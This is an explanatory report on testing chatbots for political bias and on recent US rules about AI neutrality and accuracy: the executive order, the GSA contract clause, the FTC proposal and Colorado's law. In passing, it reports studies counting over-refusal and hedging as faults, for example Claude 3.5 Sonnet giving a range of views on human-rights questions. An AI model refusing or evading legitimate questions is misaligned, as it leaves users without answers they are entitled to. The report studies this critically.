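Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, against other models. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for pairs of human raters in a similar exercise. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two graders who each passed 90% of response pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Models may also agree because they share blind spots.

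Some disagreements between the graders were about what neutrality requires. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only said that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, whereas Claude marked such pairs as failing.

### A list of faults

OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, looks for specific faults in each reply. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five:

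- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for just one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI's test has about 500 questions on 100 topics taken from US party platforms and cultural debates. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. A version of GPT-5 scores every reply from 0 (no bias) to 1.

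Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on calm questions and worse on charged ones, and angry liberal questions produced the most bias. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That total includes replies on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheets. If one reply in a hundred were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 1% of the political replies were biased.

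An automated grader may itself be politically biased. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. Grading a chatbot's reply is a different task, but the result is a reason to check automated grades against the judgments of people on the left and right.

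### Equal approval from people who disagree

Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, would let people on each side of an issue decide whether an answer is neutral. Under "maximum equal approval", a neutral answer is the one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state this formally. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that an answer y receives from the two sides. First, discard every answer that some other answer beats with one side without losing ground with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

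y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁ − s₂|

The researchers then ran a large test in the United States, using ten Reddit questions, some calm and some charged, on each of 20 divisive issues. Five models gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

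The ratings run from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve), with 0.75 for plain approval. These are averages over the 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

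Grok's row shows why the definition requires maximum as well as equal approval. The two sides rated its default answers as evenly as the balanced ones, but both liked the default answers less. By this definition, the balanced answer was best on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer was best on more than 15%.

On average, people's approval of a balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of one that took their own side. But the drop was 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting to the answer including the other side at all.

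Stray and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about an issue can agree that an answer is good. The evidence supports this, though an average of 0.68 falls short of clear approval. Fairness ratings dropped by no more than 2% from an answer on the rater's own side to the balanced one, so people apparently consider an answer that favours their side about as fair as a balanced one.

Measuring neutrality by equal approval also assumes that both sides are equally easy to please. If conservatives distrusted AI so much that they rated every answer 0.1 lower than they otherwise would, an answer would count as neutral only if it leaned conservative enough to make up the difference. Both sides rated the balanced answers almost equally, so this does not seem to have been a serious problem here, but it could be in a country where one side regards the provider as foreign or hostile.

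### Slant as users perceive it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Raters compared anonymised answers in pairs, giving 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

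Raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average, while those from Elon Musk's xAI had the second-strongest perceived left slant.

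When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, raters saw less slant and trusted the answers more. Raters from both parties agreed, so these results are hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. But Stray and colleagues point out a gap in the method, since a refusal may have no slant and still be useless.

### One pair of requests, four verdicts

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a persuasive essay in favour of abolishing the death penalty, and another asks for one in favour of keeping it. The table applies the four definitions to three ways the chatbot might respond.

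| Response | Mirrored requests | Listed faults | Equal approval | Perceived slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally strong essays | Passes | Passes, because each user asked for one side | Each essay fails | Each essay looks slanted |
| The same two-sided overview for both users | Depends on the grader | May count as a refusal | Does best | Looks neutral |
| A strong essay for abolition, a few bullet points for keeping it | Fails | Probably passes | Each reply probably fails | Each reply looks slanted |

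The verdicts in the first two rows are nearly opposite. Anthropic's test compares the two replies with each other, so two strong essays score well. Raters who see only one essay cannot know that the chatbot would have written the opposite one just as well. Based on the averages from the study by Stray and colleagues, each essay would please one side and annoy the other, but average approval across the two essays would be balanced, at about 0.6 on each side.

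Raters in that study were judging answers to ordinary questions, and might be more lenient if they knew the user had asked for a one-sided essay. That leniency would be reasonable if the user were a student preparing for a debate, who has no use for an overview. A voter who asks what to think about the death penalty, however, would be poorly served by a one-sided answer.

The third row shows a weakness in grading replies one at a time. OpenAI's grader could find no listed fault in either reply, although the chatbot had plainly given one side more help.

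For a plain question such as "Should the United States keep the death penalty?", the definitions mostly give the same result. Harrison quotes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba as saying that abolition "shows that human life is always valuable". The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and users saw it as left-leaning. It would also do badly on OpenAI's list and in an approval survey.

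### The Washington Post's test

In 2026 the Washington Post put about 30 contested questions to six chatbots and counted how many answers gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

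The Post asked so few questions that small differences, such as the single answer separating Claude and Grok, are meaningless. It also told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words, which barely leaves room for one argument. Without the Post's instructions on length and style, GPT-5.5 gives only left-leaning arguments in about a third of its answers to the same questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 does so in about a tenth. But counting arguments can also miss bias, since a chatbot could mention both sides every time and always recommend the same one.

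The table sets the Post's results beside three of the other tests. It leaves out OpenAI's test, which compared only OpenAI's own models.

| Provider | Even-handedness (Anthropic, 2025) | Perceived slant (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) | Liberal minus conservative approval (Stray and colleagues, 2026) | Only left-leaning arguments (the Post, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% | Furthest left | 0.12 | 80% |
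| Anthropic | 94–95% | – | 0.06 | 43% |
| Google | 97% | Close to neutral | 0.07 | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | Second furthest left | 0.01 | 40% |
| Meta | 66% | – | 0.10 | – |
| DeepSeek | – | Close to neutral | – | 70% |

The tests cover different generations of models, so some of the variation may reflect real changes. But OpenAI's models lean left in every test that measured the direction of bias, which would be unlikely if the tests only reflected their designers' opinions. The results for DeepSeek and xAI show how much a verdict can depend on the test. Someone choosing a neutral chatbot could find published support for either of xAI's reputations.

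### Impossible, but a matter of degree

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no chatbot could be fully neutral, whatever the test. Any way of handling a political topic involves some position, and the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. A reply halfway between left and right takes a moderate political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality would also be impossible to verify, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's true intentions are hidden.

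Political neutrality in chatbots also faces technical obstacles. Models learn from people's writing and ratings, which carry biases. Because models generate text partly at random, one that was neutral on average could still give slanted answers.

These arguments are stronger against some definitions than others. Equal approval requires only a reply that both sides accept, which need not be halfway between left and right, and it does not depend on anyone's intentions. The argument about tolerance is harder to answer, because someone who thinks the opposing view deserves no hearing will reject any test that rewards a chatbot for giving it one, and no survey result can prove that person wrong.

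Fisher and colleagues still want developers to aim for political neutrality because, as the philosopher Joseph Raz held, neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | What the developer does | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Has the model decline to answer | May withhold useful facts, such as what a minority's rights are |
| Avoidance | Has it give related information without answering | Can confuse people or imply an endorsement |
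| Reasonable pluralism | Has it present all reasonable views | Makes answers long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labels a biased answer as biased | The answer may still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | Gives every user consistent answers | Rules out helpful personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | Matches each user's own leaning | Reinforces what people already think |
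| System transparency | Publishes the model's overall leanings | Leaves the leanings in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | Encourages many models with different leanings | Can confuse people and help unsafe models spread |

Anthropic's test is closest to uniform neutrality, and Stray's definition is closest to reasonable pluralism. Some of the techniques conflict. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer cannot also mirror each user's politics, so "closer to neutral" has no single meaning until a developer picks a technique. Developers can still measure progress towards the kind of neutrality they have announced.

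Fisher and colleagues also checked which techniques models used. GPT-4o, which also did most of the labelling, gave a range of views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21%. The researchers thought a model should answer questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights directly, so they counted it as excessive caution when Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views on 68.8% of them. They therefore treated human rights as a subject on which a chatbot need not be neutral.

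### Choosing the issues and the sides

Every test depends on a list of issues, and a different list can change which chatbot ranks first. Stray and colleagues found that most default answers pleased liberals more overall, but most answers on school vouchers and the legal protection of hate speech pleased conservatives more. Grok leaned left on abortion and right on transgender athletes, so its average gap was only 0.01 partly because opposing leans cancelled out.

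Suppose a model leans ten points left on 12 issues and ten points right on 8. Its average lean is two points left. Replacing four of the left-leaning issues with ones where it leans ten points right would make the average two points right, even though the model hadn't changed. Anthropic counts every pair of prompts equally, but suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public. That test would need updating as public concerns changed.

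Testers also have to define the sides of each issue. Stray and colleagues did this with one standard survey question per issue. On abortion, they separated people who want it legal in all or most cases from people who want it illegal in all or most cases, although someone who wants a limit at 15 weeks might not fit neatly into either group. In their data, opinions on the death penalty and labour unions are only weakly related to the usual divide between liberals and conservatives, so "left-leaning" is a rough label for opposition to the death penalty.

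They suggest choosing issues from opinion data or legislative votes, and grouping people by the views they report. This would make the choices harder to rig. Pollsters and legislators would still influence the list of issues, because a topic neither has taken up could not appear on it.

### Countries without two parties

A left-right scale based on American politics fits other countries poorly. The Post counted support for single-payer health care, in which the state insures everyone, as left-leaning, but conservative governments in Canada also run such a system.

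The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a test in which Danish researchers gave popular models the questions from a 2022 election quiz that matches voters with candidates. All of the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties, which were centrist or left of centre. Denmark has about a dozen parties in parliament. A test with only two sides could have detected a lean to the left, but not a preference for one left-wing party over another. Sakhawat and colleagues likewise conclude that testing models on a single axis is not enough.

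OpenAI says early results indicate that its main kinds of bias are consistent across regions. This is plausible for faults such as volunteering an opinion, which look much the same in any language, but less so for one-sided coverage, because a grader has to know which views people in a given country consider legitimate.

Equal approval adapts better because it works with any number of groups. In Denmark, a tester could find each answer's lowest approval score from any group, then choose the answer whose lowest score is highest. The tester would still have to decide whether a party with 2% of the vote counts as a group, and whether its approval should weigh as much as that of a party with 25%. Stray and colleagues allow for approval in proportion to a group's size, a different idea of fairness that would favour majorities. The method remains unproven elsewhere because their data come only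 from the United States.

### When balance misstates the facts

The most serious danger in rewarding balance is that a chatbot will present a settled question as open, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". Anthropic's grader checks whether both replies offer similarly strong evidence, which is sensible for essays about the death penalty. But if one user asked for research showing that vaccines cause autism and another asked for research showing that they don't, an honest chatbot would fail this check, because only the second reply could offer strong evidence.

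One question in the Post's test was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy, and the answer counted towards its reputation for balance. The Decoder objects that some positions the Post treated as right-leaning conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

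The usual defence is to test neutrality only on questions of value. Stray and colleagues included questions like whether to tax carbon and left out questions like whether the climate is changing. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), a research proposal, also lists telling the truth as a separate goal and distinguishes value questions and factual questions from policy questions, which mix the two. Most political arguments are about such mixed questions. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would be lost, and an answer that gave equal space to a weak estimate and a strong one could satisfy both sides and still mislead them. Stray and colleagues expect the need to satisfy opponents to push answers towards accuracy, but they have not tested this.

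Accuracy therefore needs its own measurement. In a study by the company Forum AI, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), four leading chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The second figure is more useful because it counts only factual errors, such as an invented polling date, which need different fixes from bias towards a candidate.

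Hall accepts that facts and some matters of principle may have to outweigh users' perceptions of slant, but warns that what people take for fact can change. Partisans can also misuse the charge of false balance. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". But Americans are divided over vouchers, and the participant simply thought the other side was wrong. If testers accepted every such complaint, they could not treat any question as contested.

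## Accuracy and neutrality as legal requirements in the United States

Since July 2025, the US government has tried to make neutrality and accuracy legal obligations for AI providers, but it has not adopted a specific test for either. It started with the models that federal agencies buy, then moved on to products for the public. In the same period, Colorado replaced its law on discrimination by automated systems with a new one. Federal officials objected to both laws, arguing that such laws push companies to distort accurate results.

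### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. Its main example of the problem was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan tools that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan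 or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find them.

A tester can check a factual answer against the facts, but the rule on ideological judgements depends on what the developer intended. Suppose two models lean equally far left, one because of its training text and the other because its developer wanted it to. Their answers could be identical, yet only the second developer would have broken the rule. An agency could not tell the models apart with any of the usual tests of political neutrality, so it would need the developer's training records or internal messages.

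The order's wording would cover hidden bias in any direction, but the only dogma it names is one the administration opposes. A developer who trains a model to avoid racial stereotypes therefore has more reason to worry than one who trains it to praise free markets.

The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with guidance for agencies on applying the two "unbiased AI principles", as officials call them. Neither document sets a score that a model must reach. The guidance also allows for resellers knowing less about a model than its developer does. On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon sent its buyers three templates: a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, instructions for vendors on which documents to submit, and contract language. John Tenaglia, who signed the covering memo, wrote that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory but that each office could tailor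 the wording to the purchase and its risks. Two Pentagon offices could therefore demand different evidence of neutrality from the same provider.

### The contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, tried to write the principles into a standard contract clause. It published a draft in March 2026, a revision in June and the final language around the start of October. Most of the clause concerns the security of government data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. GSA made the clause mandatory from 19 October as a departure from its existing regulations, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

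The earlier drafts listed the unbiased AI principles in the clause itself. The June revision did not satisfy critics, and in the second round of comments the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and three other civil-liberties and civil-rights groups named those requirements among their main concerns. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA then cut the list and removed the term "unbiased AI principles" from most of the text.

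| | Executive order, 2025 | Final GSA clause, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The principles | Agencies may buy only models that follow them | No list, but contractors must supply related documents and testing methods on request |
| Accuracy | Models "shall be truthful" on questions of fact | Contractors use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" |
| Ideology | Developers must not intentionally encode ideological judgements | The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" |

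Because the October wording asks for "reasonable efforts", a contractor can defend itself by showing that it tested the model sensibly and fixed the problems it found. If the contract required truthful answers, one false answer could be evidence of a breach. The clause doesn't specify a test, so one contractor could rely on Anthropic's mirrored requests and another on a survey of users, even though such methods can rank the same models differently.

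The right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" is harder to apply. A tester can usually tell whether content was unsolicited by comparing the answer with the request, but people disagree about what is ideological. If a federal employee asks for a short history of housing in Chicago and the model mentions that lenders once refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, officials might disagree about whether this is essential history or unsolicited ideology.

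Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing models for bias but told Will that the phrase could become "code" for refusing to work with a company because of particular content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects the shorter clause to do much less harm than the drafts, though an official with a political agenda could still use it to pressure a vendor.

The software company Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said that parts of the final version could still keep companies out of government work. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the term with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". GSA itself said it wanted to reduce duplicated paperwork, clarify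 what contractors must do and make the clause commercially workable. But the executive order still binds agencies when they choose a model, so removing the definition from the contract mostly moves the decision to the officials who buy the models.

### The FTC's four steps

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, wants to apply similar ideas to products for the public. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which are those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. In December 2025, Trump directed the agency to explain how this law applies when a state requires changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

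The agency answered on 1 July 2026 with the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its argument has four steps:

1. AI companies market their products as tools that aim for the best answer the technology allows, so users reasonably expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise.
2. A company that deliberately steers its system towards some other goal, without telling users, deceives them.
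3. A company has no excuse if it did this to comply with a state law, and federal law overrides any state law that requires deception.
4. A company can avoid deceiving users by disclosing clearly that its system puts other goals ahead of what they asked for or would expect.

As evidence for the first step, the FTC quotes advertising that describes Anthropic's Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC also cites a figure, taken from a magazine column about Anthropic's research, that over 90% of users do not check a model's answers. This figure shows that people rely on chatbots, which makes deception more harmful, but it is weak evidence of what they think the company promised, since someone may skip checking a recipe because a mistake would do little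 harm.

IAPP's *A View from DC* quotes a passage in which the FTC accepts that a user may expect a balance of accuracy, brevity, clarity and relevance, or may ask for something deliberately untrue, such as entertainment.

The second step concerns deliberate design, not ordinary mistakes. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, points out that "hallucinations", false statements caused by a model's technical limits, would not in themselves break the law. The FTC's example of illegal conduct is a company that secretly trains its model to distort answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. A company that does this while advertising accuracy is hard to defend.

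*US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the theory could also apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line may be hard to draw, and says only that forcing a system to put a single ideological goal above everything else would cross it. Hardly any commercial model works like that, so the footnote gives providers little help with ordinary post-training decisions.

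The FTC's choice of examples has also raised doubts about how evenly it would enforce the policy. CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* reports that Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration, appears more than half a dozen times in the FTC's footnotes, often as an example of bias. The FTC does not mention that Elon Musk has publicly admitted to intervening when answers from xAI's Grok upset him. If xAI changed answers this way without adequate disclosure, the theory would apply to it equally.

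The FTC received over 300 comments, most of them critical. America First Legal, a conservative group, urged the FTC to adopt the statement in full, arguing that no reasonable consumer would expect a product advertised as reliable to favour liberal positions. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that most language models already carry disclosures about their output, so the FTC would struggle to prove that anyone was deceived.

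The statement is still a proposal. The FTC published it in the Federal Register on 7 July without an effective date and had published no final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would only be guidance to companies on how the agency interprets existing law. It would create no new legal duty, and the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

### Is accuracy a neutral standard?

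The FTC's argument depends on the question having an accurate answer that the company departs from. Many questions have one. If a user asks when the Second World War ended and the model gives the wrong year because its developer preferred that year, people can object without a theory of fairness.

In other tasks, it is less clear which output is accurate. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Suppose a user asks for an English translation of a Turkish sentence that means "he or she is a nurse", with no further context. One developer might train the model to answer "she is a nurse", because about nine in ten American nurses are women and "she" would usually be right for an American nurse. Another might train it to offer both translations, because always translating nurses as "she" and engineers as "he" spreads a stereotype. Both could call their model accurate, the first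 because "she" is more likely to be true of the person and the second because offering both is more faithful to the Turkish.

IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, notes a similar ambiguity in the FTC's proposal. "Accuracy" might mean that a model reflects its training data, even if the data are skewed, or that the data themselves reflect reality. A company that corrects skewed data would reduce accuracy in the first sense and improve it in the second.

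Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object that there is no untouched model whose answers could serve as the accurate baseline. Before post-training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, and it may follow a question with more questions. Developers have to train it to give answers, and in doing so they decide how cautious, thorough and polite it should be. The law firm ZwillGen makes the same point in the title of *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

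This objection shows that some steering is unavoidable, but a company can still steer dishonestly by training a model to state something the company knows is false. The FTC could limit its policy to cases like that, where a factual question has a well-supported answer and company records show that someone deliberately replaced it. Most disputes about bias would then fall outside the policy.

### Colorado's two laws

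Colorado is the FTC's main example of a state that might push companies into steering their systems. In 2024 it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law would have required companies to take precautions against algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" systems, even if no one had yet been harmed.

Colorado's law never took effect. xAI sued in April 2026 to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling developers to discriminate. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law. In May, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027.

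DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains the changes. The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers must instead tell people when they use such technology, explain its role after an adverse decision and offer meaningful human review. Providers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data, limitations and risks. Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws still apply, and if a decision breaks them, the provider and the deployer are liable in proportion to their fault. Neither can use a contract to shift that liability to the other.

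A provider therefore has less incentive to adjust its results than under the 2024 law, but some incentive remains. The FTC complains that a provider could be liable for discrimination that arises from how a customer uses its product. This is true, though dividing liability by fault should protect a provider whose customer ignored clear instructions.

The attorney general's office published draft rules in October and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Replying for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that this promise does not bind the office and that companies need at least 12 months after the final rules. The office has not published an estimate of compliance costs.

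### A hiring score that predicts well

A hiring tool shows how "accurate" and "non-discriminatory" can require different results. Suppose an employer has 300 vacancies and 1,000 applicants, 500 each from Group A and Group B. The tool gives every applicant either an 80% or a 40% chance of succeeding in the job, and these chances are correct for both groups. The applicants with an 80% chance include 200 people from Group A and 100 from Group B.

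| How the employer fills the 300 jobs | Hired from A | Hired from B | Ratio of hiring rates | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes everyone with the higher score | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) | 0.50 | 240 |
| Hires just enough from B to pass the four-fifths rule | 166 (33%) | 134 (27%) | 0.81 | 226 |
| Hires equal shares of both groups | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) | 1.00 | 220 |

In the first row, the employer makes the best use of the predictions and has a large disparate impact. To get its customers to the second row without changing how they hire, a provider would have to raise 34 people in Group B to the higher score and drop 34 people in Group A to the lower one. The tool would then report an 80% chance of success for some applicants whose real chance was 40%. If the provider sold the tool as a pure prediction of success, the employer would have good reason to feel deceived.

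But American discrimination law does not require a provider to do this. Since 1991, federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. The employer could also defend the first row in the usual way, by showing that the test predicts job performance, as long as no other test would predict it about as well with less adverse impact.

Federal officials doubt that companies will rely on this defence. In August 2026 the FTC announced in its *Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims. Like the Justice Department in June, the FTC argued that fear of liability pushes companies to balance their results by race, and it added that the defence often provides little protection in practice. It also listed the four-fifths rule among its "suspect methodologies". If the FTC is right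 about how companies behave, a law that never mentions changing scores could still lead a cautious provider to change them. The cases and opinions that the FTC cites do not show how often this happens.

The two standards conflict more directly when a second test is available. Suppose the provider drops one input, such as unbroken work history. The expected number of successful hires falls from 240 to 230, and the ratio of hiring rates rises from 0.50 to 0.75. A provider that puts accuracy first would keep the original test. One that wants to avoid disparate impact would switch if 230 is close enough to 240 to count as doing the job "about as well". Whether it is close enough depends on how much the ten successful hires matter compared with Group B's chances, a question that can't be answered from the scores.

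In other cases there is no conflict. "Success" in the training data might mean a good rating from a manager, and managers might have rated Group B too harshly. The 40% scores in Group B would then be too low, and raising them would make the tool both more accurate and less discriminatory, much as the hospital algorithm improved when it stopped using cost to measure illness. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of falsely assuming that any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate. The hospital case shows that this assumption would be wrong as a general rule, though reducing a disparity does sometimes lower accuracy, as the table shows.

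### Whether one provider can obey everyone

A provider might sell this tool to a federal agency, an employer in Denver and the public. The agency wants the provider to make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity. From January, Colorado may hold the provider liable for its share of any unlawful discrimination. The FTC may object if the provider quietly changes the scores to avoid that liability. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, protests that companies could face federal liability for complying with state laws against discrimination. If the provider also sells to European employers, the EU's AI Act will eventually require it to look for and reduce harmful bias in its data.

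The FTC argues that federal law would override Colorado's where the two conflict, but its fourth step makes a conflict harder to prove. If a company can avoid deception by telling customers that it has adjusted a system to comply with anti-discrimination law, it can obey both laws. Nothing in the description of Colorado's law suggests that companies must keep such adjustments secret, and much of the law consists of duties to disclose.

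Arnold & Porter's law firm analysis *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes a possible answer from the FTC. Federal law can also override a state law that obstructs its purpose, even when a company could comply with both. The agency might argue that Colorado pressures companies into changes too technical or too variable to disclose properly. No court had tested the FTC's theory when the agency published the proposal, and the agency stated in its August policy on disparate impact that it was not overriding state law.

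Disclosure is also difficult. The FTC has warned that a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and that a one-time notice may fail if later advertising contradicts it. Arnold & Porter say it is unclear whether a company could simply state that its system complies with anti-discrimination law. A provider that sells through other companies faces a further problem, because those companies may alter the model and write their own advertisements.

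Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, asked the FTC to clarify that companies may still prevent discrimination and stereotypes, as long as they do not falsify facts. That clarification would remove much of the uncertainty about chatbots. It would not resolve the second hiring test, where the provider has to choose between two predictions, neither of which is falsified.

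### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to control private speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered state laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. Texas defended its law as a way to correct feeds it considered skewed against conservatives. The court rejected that aim, holding that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. However, it sent the cases back to lower courts without a final ruling on the laws.

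Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argue that the same principle protects chatbots. They say a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech, and mostly not commercial speech, which gets weaker protection. They conclude that a regulator that punishes ideological bias in them would be doing what Texas tried to do. But the courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

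The likely reply, according to Arnold & Porter, is that the FTC would be policing misleading commercial claims about models, not the models' answers. An AI company has no more constitutional right to advertise a model as objective after secretly training it not to be than a car maker has to exaggerate fuel economy.

Szóka and colleagues answer that the FTC cannot judge a claim of accuracy without judging whether the answers are accurate. They recall that in 2004 the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, refused to act against Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because that would have meant evaluating the news itself. Encyclopaedia publishers have promised impartiality for over a century, and the FTC has not tested their articles for bias.

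The agency has acted against publishers' advertising that made specific promises. In 1967 it ruled against Rodale Press, whose advertisements led readers to believe that a book would let them prevent most diseases. Szóka and colleagues accept that an AI company making similar health claims today might be liable, because evidence could show that the claims are false.

The reply therefore works for some claims and not for others. If a company advertises that its chatbot has no hidden political instructions, but its system prompt tells the chatbot to favour one party, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the prompt without deciding whether any answer was true. If the company promises only to be "helpful and objective", the agency would have to read the chatbot's answers and decide how far they differed from those an objective chatbot would have given. The first case depends on a specific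 promise, which a company worried about enforcement could stop making.

The objection is also weaker against the GSA clause than against the FTC, because a government has more freedom to specify what it buys than to regulate what others may buy. A provider that dislikes the terms can decline the contract, though one that depends on federal customers may find it easier to change the model for everybody.

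## How model providers set default behaviour

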